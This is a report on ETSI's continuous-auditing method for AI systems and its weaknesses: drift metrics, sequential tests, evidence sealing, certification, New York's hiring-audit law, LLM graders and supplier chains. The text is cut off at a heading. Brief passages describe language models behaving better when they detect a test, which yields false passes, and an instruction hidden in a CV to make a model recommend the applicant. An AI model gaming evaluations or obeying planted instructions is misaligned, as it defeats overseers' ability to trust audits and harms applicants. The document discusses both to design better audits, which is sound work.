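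A large online shop sells far more than 200 items a day, so chance is unlikely to explain an index of 0.27 for its total sales. It could easily explain the same figure for a rarely bought type of product. Checking more variables also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the software checks 20 unrelated variables with 100 records each, the chance that at least one index exceeds 0.20 without drift is about 30%. In ETSI's example, ACME compares several variables but reports one number, and ETSI TS 104 008 does not explain how ACME combines them.

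Large samples cause a different problem. A standard statistical test checks whether the data has changed at all, so with a million records it will detect changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues propose first deciding how much change is tolerable, such as 5 percentage points in any bin. Their test then raises an alarm only if there is good evidence of a larger change. This would suit CABCA well, because a company could justify a limit of 5 percentage points, based on how a change of that size affects its forecasts, more easily than it could justify an index of 0.20.

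However, a statistical test cannot correct for a poor choice of comparison data. If the training data covers a whole year, sales on a Saturday in December will differ from it every year. The index would be high, but a model that has learned the effects of weekends and Christmas might still forecast those sales well. Comparing each day with the same season in earlier years would be better.

### Drift and accuracy

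Data drift does not always make a model less accurate. If the shop sells more cheap products but price affects demand as before, the forecasts may remain good. Separate changes can also cancel each other out. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how one change in a bank's customers may raise their predicted risk while another lowers it, leaving the average unchanged.

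Accuracy can also fall when the inputs don't drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers will repay overdue debts. Rising prices may leave people less able to pay, while the model's information about them stays the same. In the shop's case, a competitor might start selling the same products for less. The model's inputs, such as the shop's own prices and the day of the week, would not change, but its forecasts could be twice the actual sales. If recent sales were also an input, the index would eventually rise, but only after the forecasts had gone wrong.

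Banks have a good reason to rely on an indirect measure because, as du Pisanie and colleagues explain, a bank that predicts whether customers will default within 12 months has to wait a year to check its predictions. The online shop forecasts only the coming week, so it can compare its forecasts with actual sales a few days later. ETSI's example lists accuracy as a quality dimension but has no metric for it. A weekly measure of forecast error would track accuracy better than the index, which could still give early warning between checks. The shop would have to handle sold-out products separately, since their sales understate demand.

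ACME's plan to retrain the model is also premature. Du Pisanie and colleagues stress that a high index can come from either a real change in the population or a problem with how a variable is measured, so the business has to investigate the cause. If a software error had recorded some prices in the wrong currency, retraining would train the model on faulty data.

Retraining would probably lower the index in either case, because the new training data would include recent sales. As with the hiring system's ratio, a pass in the next cycle would not prove that the correction had worked.

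### Repeated checks

Because CABCA repeats its checks, even a small chance of a false alarm adds up. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of raising one, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The ticket assistant would have this problem. Suppose the true detection rate is 0.3% and ACME scans 1,000 outputs a week. A check fails if there are six or more detections, which would happen about 8% of the time, so the system would fail around four checks a year without having changed. Staff might start to ignore the failures, or spend time correcting faults that do not exist.

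Repetition can also produce false passes. A system with a true leak rate of 0.8% passes about 19% of checks, but if ACME scanned five new samples and reported only the best, the system's chance of passing would be about 65%. ETSI requires companies to store every result, so an auditor could discover this if ACME followed the rule.

In an ordinary statistical test, an auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. An auditor who instead keeps checking the data and stops as soon as the result is significant will raise too many false alarms. A sequential test lets the auditor check after every new record while still limiting false alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a sequential test for whether a model treats two groups equally.

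The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is fair. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets on the difference between the model's outputs for the two groups. The gambler can use earlier results to decide how much to bet, but has to place each bet before seeing the next result. If the model is fair, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the betting continues. If the gambler reaches €20, the auditor has good evidence that the model is unfair.

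The same idea can be adapted to leaks. Suppose the gambler bets against the claim that no more than 0.5% of outputs contain personal data. Each leak doubles the gambler's money, and each clean output reduces it by about 0.5%. At a true rate of exactly 0.5%, the gains and losses balance on average:

0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × 0.99497 = 1

At a lower rate, the gambler loses money on average. At a true rate of 1%, the gambler's money tends to grow and would reach €20 after fewer than 2,000 outputs on average, or within about two weeks at 1,000 outputs a week.

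Protecting against false alarms slows detection. With ETSI's simple threshold, a system with a true leak rate of 1% would fail its first check of 1,000 outputs about 93% of the time. A sensible compromise would be to have someone read the flagged outputs whenever a weekly check fails, but use the sequential test to determine the formal status. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the leak rate is below 0.5%. To prove that, a company would have to test the claim that the rate is at least 0.5%.

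Chugg and colleagues tested their method on credit default, US census and insurance data, and showed that it can keep running when a company retrains its model. This makes it a good fit for CABCA, although a provider would need to start a new test after correcting a fault.

A system with many requirements needs a further adjustment. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A common solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the ten tests, so the gambler in each must reach €200 instead of €20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses other ways of combining tests across several streams of data. ETSI's measurement criteria do not cover repeated or multiple tests.

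### How the examples compare with ETSI's own rules

Neither example follows all the binding requirements for operationalization:

| Requirement | Support-ticket assistant | Demand forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Document each risk and link it to a requirement | Risk in the introduction, but no record | Risk in the introduction, but no record |
| Identify known sources of measurement uncertainty | False alarms mentioned, but not missed leaks | None |
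| Cover any AI in the measuring tool | No error estimate for the name-recognition model | No AI mentioned |
| Justify the threshold by use, context and risk class | An "acceptable level of risk", with no reason or class | A rule of thumb, with no class |
| Include the four compulsory quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability only | Robustness and accuracy only |

Some of these gaps are understandable, since each example covers a single requirement and a full specification for a real system would cover more. The most serious gap is the lack of uncertainty estimates, which could change both verdicts. The ticket assistant may be over its limit, and the forecaster's index could be high by chance if the sample was small.

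The forecaster's report also relies on a rule missing from its specification. It describes the fault as an index above the threshold "for three consecutive days". The requirement and the metric specify only a daily check and a limit of 0.20, so software configured from these records would fail the system on the first day the index exceeded the limit.

Waiting for three days is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms. If chance pushes the index over the limit on 35% of days, the probability that it does so on any given three days in a row is only about 4%. But the probability of at least one such run in a month is almost 60%, so the rule can't replace a larger sample.

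The wait also delays the response to real drift. If the three days were 5, 6 and 7 August, ACME would have until 15 August to correct a fault it first measured on 5 August. The shop orders its stock a week ahead, so it could place at least one more order using forecasts from a system its provider already considers non-conformant.

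## Who judges the results and who controls the evidence

In both of ETSI's examples, a company called ACME measures its own system, and the only assessors listed in the records are its own departments. The assessor listed for the measurements is the MLOps team, which in many companies also builds and runs the models. TS 104 008 offers more independent arrangements, but in all of them the provider produces the evidence.

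### The three modes

Clause 6 sets out three modes: self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification. All three use the same measurement cycle but differ in who reads the report and who vouches for the result.

| Task | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the scope and metrics | Provider | Provider, with a check by the outside body | Provider, possibly with a check by the certification body |
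| Run the measurements | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Review the report | Provider | Provider, then the outside body | Provider, then the certification body |
| Attest the result | Provider | Usually the outside body | Certification body |

In self-assessment, the company that sells the hiring software decides whether the software conforms and tells its customers the result. ETSI requires the auditing party to be independent and lists four safeguards: separate roles, objective measurements, the option of an outside assessor, and transparency. But here one company has both roles and has not used an outside assessor. The objectivity of the measurements is limited by the company's choice of metric, and transparency is limited because the public receives only summaries. The company could at least separate the team that builds the system from the team that assesses it, but the specification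 does not require this.

In third-party assessment, an independent body receives the report and the evidence and makes its own decision. ETSI leaves the details to that body, which could read a report each month, or connect its software to the provider's through an application programming interface (API) and update its verdict after every cycle.

A customer that audits its supplier fits neither mode. Kuch and Kirmes explain that, in the standard terminology, the provider is the first party, an organisation with an interest in using the product is the second party, and an independent body is the third. An employer's contract could give it the right to inspect the hiring software. The employer would have good reason to do so, since rejected applicants may sue it.

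Certification is optional. The provider first completes a self-assessment or a third-party assessment, and an accredited certification body then audits the report and its evidence. The body can issue a certificate and later revoke it. If the provider assessed itself, the certification body may be the first outsider to examine the system.

### The "living certificate"

ETSI suggests that much of the certification could be automated. The certification body's software would read the provider's results through a secure interface, apply the rules of a certification scheme, and renew or revoke the certificate. The specification calls this a "living certificate". If the scheme required a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.80 and the hiring system's weekly result fell to 0.75, the software could revoke the certificate the same day, and customers would not have to wait for the next annual audit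 to find out.

Reacting this quickly causes problems when the results vary by chance. ACME's ticket assistant could fail about four weekly checks a year by chance, and a scheme that revoked the certificate after every failure would needlessly withdraw and restore it each time. The scheme would need a rule about repeated failures or a short period for corrections, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's plan for cloud services, but TS 104 008 has neither.

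The specification also divides liability for the automated process. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity, and the certification body for applying the scheme's decision rules impartially and correctly. For example, the provider is responsible if an engineer deletes unfavourable log entries, and the certification body is responsible if its software wrongly counts 0.75 as a pass. A voluntary specification cannot create legal liability by itself, so the parties would have to write this division into a contract.

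Neither duty clearly covers the choice of a bad metric. Suppose the hiring company chose the disparate impact ratio, but only the equal opportunity difference would have shown that suitable women were less likely to be selected than suitable men. If the evidence is genuine and the certification body's software applies the rule correctly, the company and the certification body have both done what ETSI asks of them in the automated process, but the certificate is misleading. The contract should therefore also state who is responsible for the choice of metric.

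### What the provider controls

In every mode, the auditee defines the scope, leads the operationalization, builds the measuring infrastructure and oversees the cycles. An outside auditor works with evidence the auditee supplied and criteria the auditee wrote. This is the method's main weakness, because the auditee can influence the result before anyone else sees it.

ETSI TS 104 008 requires the auditing party to "verify or formally accept" the scope and the operationalization "where applicable". It gives third-party assessment as an example of where this applies, but does not mention certification. To verify the hiring system's set-up, an auditor would have to ask why the company chose this ratio, whether the logs cover every applicant, and which risks the company decided to accept, whereas an auditor who formally accepts the set-up might only need to read and sign a file.

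ETSI TS 104 008 is unclear about whether a certification body may see the full operationalization specification. Under the clause on roles, the body bases its assessment on the evidence and the operationalization documentation, but the table of documents for each audience gives the full specification only to the provider. In both worked examples, ACME also marks the record of the measurement method as confidential. An auditor should ask for the complete specification before agreeing to the work, since a list of results will not show which risks the provider left out.

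### Sealing the measurements

The sealing and fingerprinting in Knoblauch and Großmann's 2023 design would make it harder for a provider to alter its own evidence. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor checks the scope, the metrics and the measuring software.
2. The auditor takes a digital fingerprint of the code and settings, called a hash. This is a short string calculated from the files, and changing even one character in a file produces a different string.
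3. The auditee runs the approved software in a sealed package, such as a container, which holds a program together with everything it needs to run.
4. Each delivery of evidence carries the auditor's signature, and the receiving software checks the signature before it evaluates the results.
5. If the scope or the software changes, the auditor verifies it and takes a new fingerprint.

The auditor and certification body could also run their own software on the auditee's premises, in a protected environment that they supply and seal. Confidential records might then not have to leave the company. The certification body would also record how often each check is due, so it could notice a missing one.

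TS 104 008 contains no such procedure. Its only line on integrity is "Integrity checks support data provenance and auditability." ETSI does not specify what to check, who should check it or what happens if a check fails. The required encryption and access limits protect stored evidence from outsiders, but the provider normally decides who has access. Sealing needs an outside auditor, which may be why ETSI left it out of a method that also allows self-assessment. A provider can still add it, and a customer can ask for it in a contract.

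Sealing would prevent some problems but not others:

| Problem | Would sealing reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer changes the formula for the ratio | Yes, because the fingerprint changes |
| A manager lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 | Yes, if the fingerprint covers the settings |
| Somebody replaces a result before sending it | Only if the sealed software signs each result |
| The model in service differs from the one tested | Only if the seal also covers the model in service |
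| The log leaves out some rejected applicants | No |
| The metric misses the discrimination | No |

The 2023 design uses a signature to certify the set-up. A provider that could copy the signature could attach it to invented figures. The sealed software could prevent this by signing each result with a key that the provider cannot read. Knoblauch and Großmann report no test of whether a dishonest provider could bypass the seal.

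Incomplete logs are harder to deal with. The hiring system failed its check with a ratio of 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75. If the log leaves out 63 of the 850 rejected women, the sealed software counts 150 shortlisted women out of 937, or 16.0%. It calculates correctly, but from incomplete data, so the ratio rises to just over 0.80 and the check passes. This could happen without dishonesty, for instance if the logging program drops applications that take too long to process.

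An auditor could catch the gap by comparing the log with a count from another source, such as the employer's own record of applications received. AT&T's auditing system similarly compared the amount billed with the value of the invoices received. Such comparisons would not help with a badly chosen metric, which an auditor can recognize only by understanding what the requirement is meant to achieve.

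### How much access an auditor needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs to the system and see its outputs. Tests with this access give concrete evidence about the particular system, work for any type of model, and are easy to repeat. They also expose fewer of the provider's secrets than stronger forms of access would. For the hiring system, an auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the scores.

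TS 104 008 does not guarantee even this. The outside party receives results and reports, but no clause gives it a right to query the system. Adding this right would be a fairly simple improvement. It would also help the auditor detect incomplete logs, because it would know which test applications it had submitted and could check that they appear in the log.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to enter inputs and see a model's outputs. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can search for weaknesses more directly than by trying different inputs. If they can also see the code, training data and internal test results, they can examine how the developers built the system and design better tests.

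Suppose the hiring model gives lower scores to people with career breaks. An auditor who submits CVs that differ only in gender would find no difference in scores. Women could still do worse in practice if more of them than men have taken time off to care for children. An auditor aware that the model used career breaks would know to test for this.

A provider that follows TS 104 008 already keeps much of this evidence, including code, settings and model weights where they apply, so it would have little more to collect before sharing it with an auditor. Providers have legitimate reasons for caution, since the files may contain trade secrets, personal data or details useful to an attacker. An auditor could examine the most sensitive files on the provider's premises.

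More access does not rule out deception. Black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the same system that ordinary users get, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes them as guaranteed to be faithful without that condition. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while the test was running. Similarly, if an auditor's queries came through a special account, a provider could send them to a fairer model than the one real applicants face.

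Some simple precautions would make this harder. The auditor could submit test applications through the normal form at unannounced times. The auditor could also take a fingerprint of the model in service and compare it with the approved model's. A fingerprint supplied by the provider would be weaker evidence, because the provider could send the approved model's fingerprint while running another model.

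### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried combining independent audits with a scope that companies decide for themselves. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

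The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its use of the tool.

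For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3%. The missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. Some may have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and not published them. The researchers could not tell these cases apart, and called the situation "null compliance".

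Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain this, since those with worse results had a reason to keep them private. The law does not prohibit a low ratio, but publishing one could expose an employer to a discrimination claim. According to the study, the maximum fine for ignoring the law is $547,500 a year, and discrimination cases can cost much more.

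A provider using CABCA has similar discretion when it sets the scope or accepts a risk. A New York job seeker who finds no audit learns nothing from its absence, but TS 104 008 requires the provider to document its scope, so an auditor who receives the document can at least see what the provider included.

Later research also raised doubts about the audits that employers did publish. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Most reported no results that suggested a breach of the four-fifths rule. However, many applicants had not given their race or gender. When the researchers allowed for this missing data, they found that the tools could often have fallen below the four-fifths threshold.

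Missing gender data can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the hiring system shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.85. Another 100 people applied without stating their gender, and the system rejected them all. If they were all women, the true ratio would be 15.5% ÷ 20% = 0.77. An automated check would repeat this error every week unless the company also measured how much data was missing.

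The city's own supervision did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

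According to DLA Piper, the department had not consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in enforcement generally.

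### The case for self-assessment

Because New York's law requires independent auditors, experience there also shows that using an outside auditor does not guarantee a good report. Self-assessment has some advantages over a weak external audit.

A provider's engineers know which data the model uses, where it failed during development and which customers complained. *Null Compliance* notes that New York employers and the auditors they hire, by contrast, typically have no direct access to the software vendor's internal systems and training data, although a proper audit needs both.

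Self-assessment is also faster and cheaper. An engineer who sees the ratio fall can investigate the same day, without first negotiating a confidentiality agreement. If an outside auditor spent half a day on every weekly report, a single system would take 26 working days a year. An automated connection would reduce this time, but someone would still have to interpret the unusual results.

There may not be enough auditors for that much work. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 520 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But firms that independently assess other companies' systems are a relatively small part of this market and face many barriers.

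How much outside checking a system needs depends partly on whether the people it could harm would notice a fault. The online shop would soon notice if its sales forecasts were wrong, and it could change supplier, so self-assessment is probably enough for that system. A rejected job applicant cannot see how the software treated other applicants, so the hiring system needs an outside assessor.

That outsider does not have to review every cycle. The provider could run the weekly checks itself, while an auditor verifies the set-up at the start and after major changes, and repeats a few measurements each year without warning. TS 104 008 allows this combination, because a self-assessment can feed into certification. The auditor could then spend their limited time on whether the metrics are well chosen and the logs are complete, which the automated checks cannot judge.

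### Accreditation and automated decisions

Accreditation is the usual way to check the organisations that check others. As Kuch and Kirmes explain, an accreditation body assesses whether a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. In Europe, governments authorise the accreditation bodies. The system also supports trade, because when countries recognise each other's assessments, companies do not have to repeat them.

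ETSI requires accreditation for certification but not for third-party assessment. A provider can therefore choose any external body it considers independent. The specification sets no limits on fees or other business between the two, so a customer has reason to ask about both.

Accredited bodies work under the ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17067 covers the schemes they use. Kuch and Kirmes describe how a body could certify an AI system by combining activities such as testing the model, inspecting the data and auditing the organisation. The body could also monitor the system after issuing the certificate, and CABCA's regular measurements would fit well into that stage.

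Kuch and Kirmes write that specific certification schemes for AI are missing. Someone would have to write a scheme with common metrics and limits for hiring software before certificates for two hiring systems could mean the same thing. ETSI's description of the living certificate assumes that such a scheme exists.

The existing rules also limit how much of the decision software can make. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certification body to assign at least one person to make the certification decision, and that person must not have taken part in the evaluation. Software can collect the evidence, compare it with the thresholds and recommend a result, but an accredited body could not leave the initial decision entirely to it. Renewing a certificate without human review would probably also conflict with the rules.

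A modified living certificate could work. When a check fails, software could immediately mark the certificate as under review in a public register, and a person could then decide whether to suspend or withdraw it. Customers would still get a warning on the same day, and the provider would not lose its certificate because of a chance failure.

### Certifying the organisation instead of the system

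Companies can already obtain an AI certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, but it covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Certification bodies carry out these audits under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifying management systems. At the hiring company, an auditor would check that staff assess risks, monitor results and correct faults, but the certificate would not establish that suitable women have a fair chance of reaching the shortlist.

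Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) emphasise in *CEDAR-42001* that conformity with the standard does not certify that a system is safe or secure in use. They divided the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. The operator met 89.9% of the requirements, but only 34.3% of its conforming practices reached the researchers' category for high assurance. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the operator was invented, these figures illustrate the gap between conformity and assurance but do not show how large it is in real organisations.

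Surve and colleagues also examined a real accident from October 2023, in which another vehicle pushed a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then began to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. It had failed to track the person's location, and its software responded unsafely. Finding those faults in advance would have required technical tests. Investigators also found failures in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident, which an audit of its management could have examined.

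Kuch and Kirmes place more value on certifying management. They call it "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict. A well-run company can restrict where it uses a model, monitor the inputs and outputs, and limit the damage from mistakes, even if experts have not agreed on how to test the model. Certification is useful to a customer choosing a supplier, but the customer cannot tell from it which of the supplier's products work well.

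ETSI makes the same distinction and aims CABCA at the individual system. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the references necessary for applying TS 104 008, but does not require certification to that standard. A company could usefully combine CABCA with a management-system audit. CABCA's reports would give the management auditor evidence that the company monitors its systems and corrects faults. The auditor could also interview the named risk owner to find out whether that person understood the risks they accepted.

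## Language models and systems with several suppliers

Software can compare a numerical sales forecast or a shortlist of names with a threshold, but a language model produces text, which is harder to score. The company that sells the finished product has also often obtained the model from another company, and may know little about how it works.

### A trial on medical images

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025) applies CABCA to a system that answers questions about medical images. A doctor might show such a system an X-ray and ask whether a bone is broken. The system was trained on ROCO (Radiology Objects in COntext), a collection of captioned radiology images.

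The requirements came from a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, published by an association of German notified bodies. This source is more realistic than ETSI's invented examples, because notified bodies assess real medical devices. But the trial was a proof of concept that used only part of the questionnaire, and Knoblauch also helped develop the method. The best test of whether CABCA protects patients would be to plant faults in a system, such as wrongly labelled images, and count how many the checks detect.

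Scoring the answers is a problem for any system of this kind. A simple metric counts how many words of an answer also appear in the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "The scan shows a fracture":

| System's answer | Matching words | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The scan shows no fracture" | 4 of 5 (80%) | No |
| "One of the bones is broken" | 1 of 6 (17%) | Yes |

The dangerous answer scores almost five times as high as the correct one. *SURE-VQA*, a study of robustness in medical systems of this type, concludes that such metrics often do not capture the meaning of an answer and that evaluators need language models to grade answers.

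The study also recommends simple baselines. If the answer to 70% of the yes-or-no questions in a test is "no", a system can score 70% without using the image. A provider could run the same questions with and without the images in every cycle, and set a minimum difference between the two scores.

Robustness tests need similar care. According to *SURE-VQA*, a system that handles artificial changes to its inputs may not handle real ones. For example, a system's answers might stay the same when a provider blurs some test images, but it could still fail on images from another hospital's scanner.

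### AI models as graders

A language model used as a grader typically reads the question, the correct answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. ETSI requires the company to include the grader in its assessment of uncertainty. To do this properly, the company has to have people grade some of the same answers.

*NPCBench* (2026) illustrates the work involved. It is a benchmark for AI systems that reason about the care of patients with a cancer of the upper throat, and its automated grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. For one audit, the researchers collected 811 labels on 48 answers, with each label covering one criterion. They deliberately included answers on which the graders disagreed, criteria that affected patients' safety, and some control cases.

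Seventeen of the answers broke off too early for physicians to judge, so the researchers excluded them and their 263 labels. Of the remaining 548 labels, 286 came from answers that also looked incomplete but that physicians could still judge. Leaving out these 286 labels did not change the ranking of the graders.

This design is useful for choosing between graders. But a provider using CABCA also needs to know how often its grader is wrong about ordinary answers, which a sample with many difficult cases cannot show directly. The 548 labels also came from only 31 answers, so they are not independent.

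One of the graders in *NPCBench* was Qwen3.6-27B, and the audit included answers from Qwen3.6-27B-Instruct. Using closely related models as grader and audited system is risky because they may make the same mistakes. If both have learned the same wrong dose for a drug, the grader will mark it as correct.

Even a fairly good grader can distort a metric. Suppose the hiring company adds a language model that summarises each CV for the recruiters. The company requires that no more than 3% of summaries omit a qualification the job calls for. Its grader detects 80% of the omissions but also wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries. If the true omission rate is 2%, the grader flags 6.5% of summaries on average, so the system fails even though it meets the requirement.

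The company can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

**True rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of omissions found − false alarm rate)**

Here, (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%. The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Estimated omission rate | Result with a limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% | Fail |
| 5% | 2.0% | Pass |
| 6% | 0.7% | Pass |

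To measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 1,800 good summaries. The company would also need separate error rates for women's and men's CVs, because if the grader raised more false alarms about summaries of women's CVs, the company could find a gender gap that did not exist.

An AI model used to check the grader also needs to be checked. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, calls this the bootstrapping problem and argues that somebody independent has to establish at some point that the checking system works. Brown has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he runs BABL AI, which sells independent audits. The argument is still sound, because two unreliable models can give the same wrong answer.

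Brown recommends an independent evaluation of the whole monitoring set-up before anyone relies on its results, repeated at planned intervals and after significant changes. Brown cites TS 104 008 in support, writing that the outside auditor takes responsibility for the operationalization specification. That reading somewhat overstates the auditor's role, since the auditor may just "formally accept" the specification.

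A new version of the grader also counts as a significant change. It may mark more summaries as faulty even if the hiring system hasn't changed. The company should therefore keep the grader on one version, and run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

### Varying answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. ETSI requires companies to identify randomness in the AI system and the measuring tools as a source of uncertainty, and to describe how repeatable their measurements are.

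Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. *NPCBench* set it to zero for the Qwen grader. This makes a grader more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The hiring company should test its summaries at the temperature the product uses, since a test at zero may miss errors that applicants would encounter.

One run per CV also cannot distinguish two very different faults. Suppose 4% of summaries omit an important qualification. The model may always fail on the same CVs, for instance those that list foreign degrees, or every CV may have a 4% chance of a bad summary. Running the test five times on each CV reveals the difference:

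| | The same CVs always fail | Every CV has a 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| CVs that fail in one run | 4% | 4% |
| CVs that fail at least once in five runs | 4% | 18% |
| CVs that fail all five runs | 4% | Almost none |

The first fault is worse for the applicants concerned, because someone with a foreign degree could apply to many employers that use the software and be at a disadvantage every time. A metric that reports only the average would give both systems the same score.

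### Agents

A language model can also work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps and using other software. A hiring agent might search for candidates, write to them and book interviews. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a 50-step task has about a 61% chance of containing no mistakes.

The provider has to examine the record of the agent's actions as well as the final result. An agent may schedule an interview for the right time but send the candidate's medical information to the wrong person while arranging it.

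Some of these checks suit CABCA very well. For example, software can compare the recipient of every email with a list of permitted addresses, and no one has to interpret the result. But a person or an AI grader has to judge whether an email misled a candidate about the job.

Testers usually run agents in a copy of the working environment so that the agents do not write to real candidates. Making the copy safer may also make it less like the real environment.

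### Tests and live use

Such differences matter because language models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Some have written in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Unusually tidy CVs for invented applicants could be enough to reveal one. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its provider could get a false pass in every cycle. A language model may learn to do this without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers programmed to recognise emissions tests.

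The provider can look for this by comparing test results with live results. Suppose 1% of summaries are faulty in tests and 3% in live use. The provider could run a sample of the live CVs through the test environment, if data protection law allows it. If the rate is still 3%, the original test CVs were unrepresentative, because they were easier or because the model recognised them. If it falls to 1%, something in the test environment is changing the model's behaviour.

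However, live results are a poor way to find rare but serious failures. Suppose one summary in 100,000 falsely states that an applicant has a criminal record, and the applicant might lose the job without learning why. With 2,000 applications a week, the company would expect about one such summary a year, with a 35% chance of none in a given year. If staff checked a random 5% of the summaries, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding a case that year.

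The company could test for such failures by writing several hundred CVs for people who share a name with a convicted criminal, or by hiding an instruction in a CV that tells the model to recommend the applicant. These cases may be rare in a normal week, so a provider needs evidence from both targeted tests and routine use. It should report the two separately so that thousands of routine successes do not hide a few serious failures.

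### Using a supplier's results

A product may combine one company's language model with a second company's data and a third company's servers. ETSI addresses this with nested operationalization, in which each company assesses its own part and the provider of the finished system reads the results automatically. For the CV summaries, it would work like this:

1. The developer of the language model assesses the model and makes the results available through a machine-readable interface.
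2. The hiring company adds a measurement to its operationalization specification. This measurement does not analyse the company's own logs but requests the developer's latest results.
3. Software compares those results with the hiring company's requirement, for example that the model resists a certain type of attack.
4. The outcome goes into the hiring company's report, along with its own measurements.

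The model developer can request results from its cloud company in the same way. ETSI calls this a recursive "chain of assurance". The chain could save a lot of work, since thousands of companies could use one assessment of a popular model. It suits properties that are the same in every product, such as the encryption on a server.

Other properties depend on how the parts work together. Suppose one supplier's software filters out incomplete applications, another supplier's language model checks qualifications, and the hiring company's own software selects the shortlist. At each stage, women pass at 90% of the men's rate. Each part meets the threshold of 0.80, but the ratio for the whole system is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73, which fails. The hiring company therefore has to measure the complete system even if every supplier reports a pass.

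ETSI doesn't explain how a supplier's status should affect the status of the finished system. If the language model is "partially compliant", the hiring company has to decide what that means for its own system. ETSI also doesn't require an outside body to check each supplier, so every company in the chain could be assessing itself.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain depends on suppliers' cooperation, and TS 104 008 cannot compel a supplier to publish anything. If the developer provides no results, the hiring company can still send test CVs to the model and examine the summaries. It can't inspect the training data, or the model weights that ETSI lists as evidence, because the developer keeps both.

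A supplier may also have tested its model for a different use from the customer's. A developer might test its model on general questions in English, while the hiring company uses it to summarise German CVs. The developer of a general model cannot know how every customer will use it, so a result of "compliant" alone is not much help. The hiring company also needs the measured values, a description of the test data and the exact version of the model.

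The version matters because a supplier can change a model it runs on its own servers. An update should trigger a new assessment, but the hiring company cannot start one if it doesn't know about the change. The company could send the same 200 test CVs every day and compare the summaries. If an update affected 2% of CVs, there would be a 98% chance of it affecting at least one of the 200. The company would first have to measure how much the summaries normally vary, to avoid mistaking random differences for updates.

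A better solution is a contract that guarantees a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal. A company can also run an open model on its own servers, where no supplier can change it. In Knoblauch's traffic example from 2023, the vehicle classifier used open-source models that the operator improved with its own data. An operator that runs an open model itself can take a fingerprint of it, but also has to do more of the testing.

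### What the AI Act requires suppliers to share

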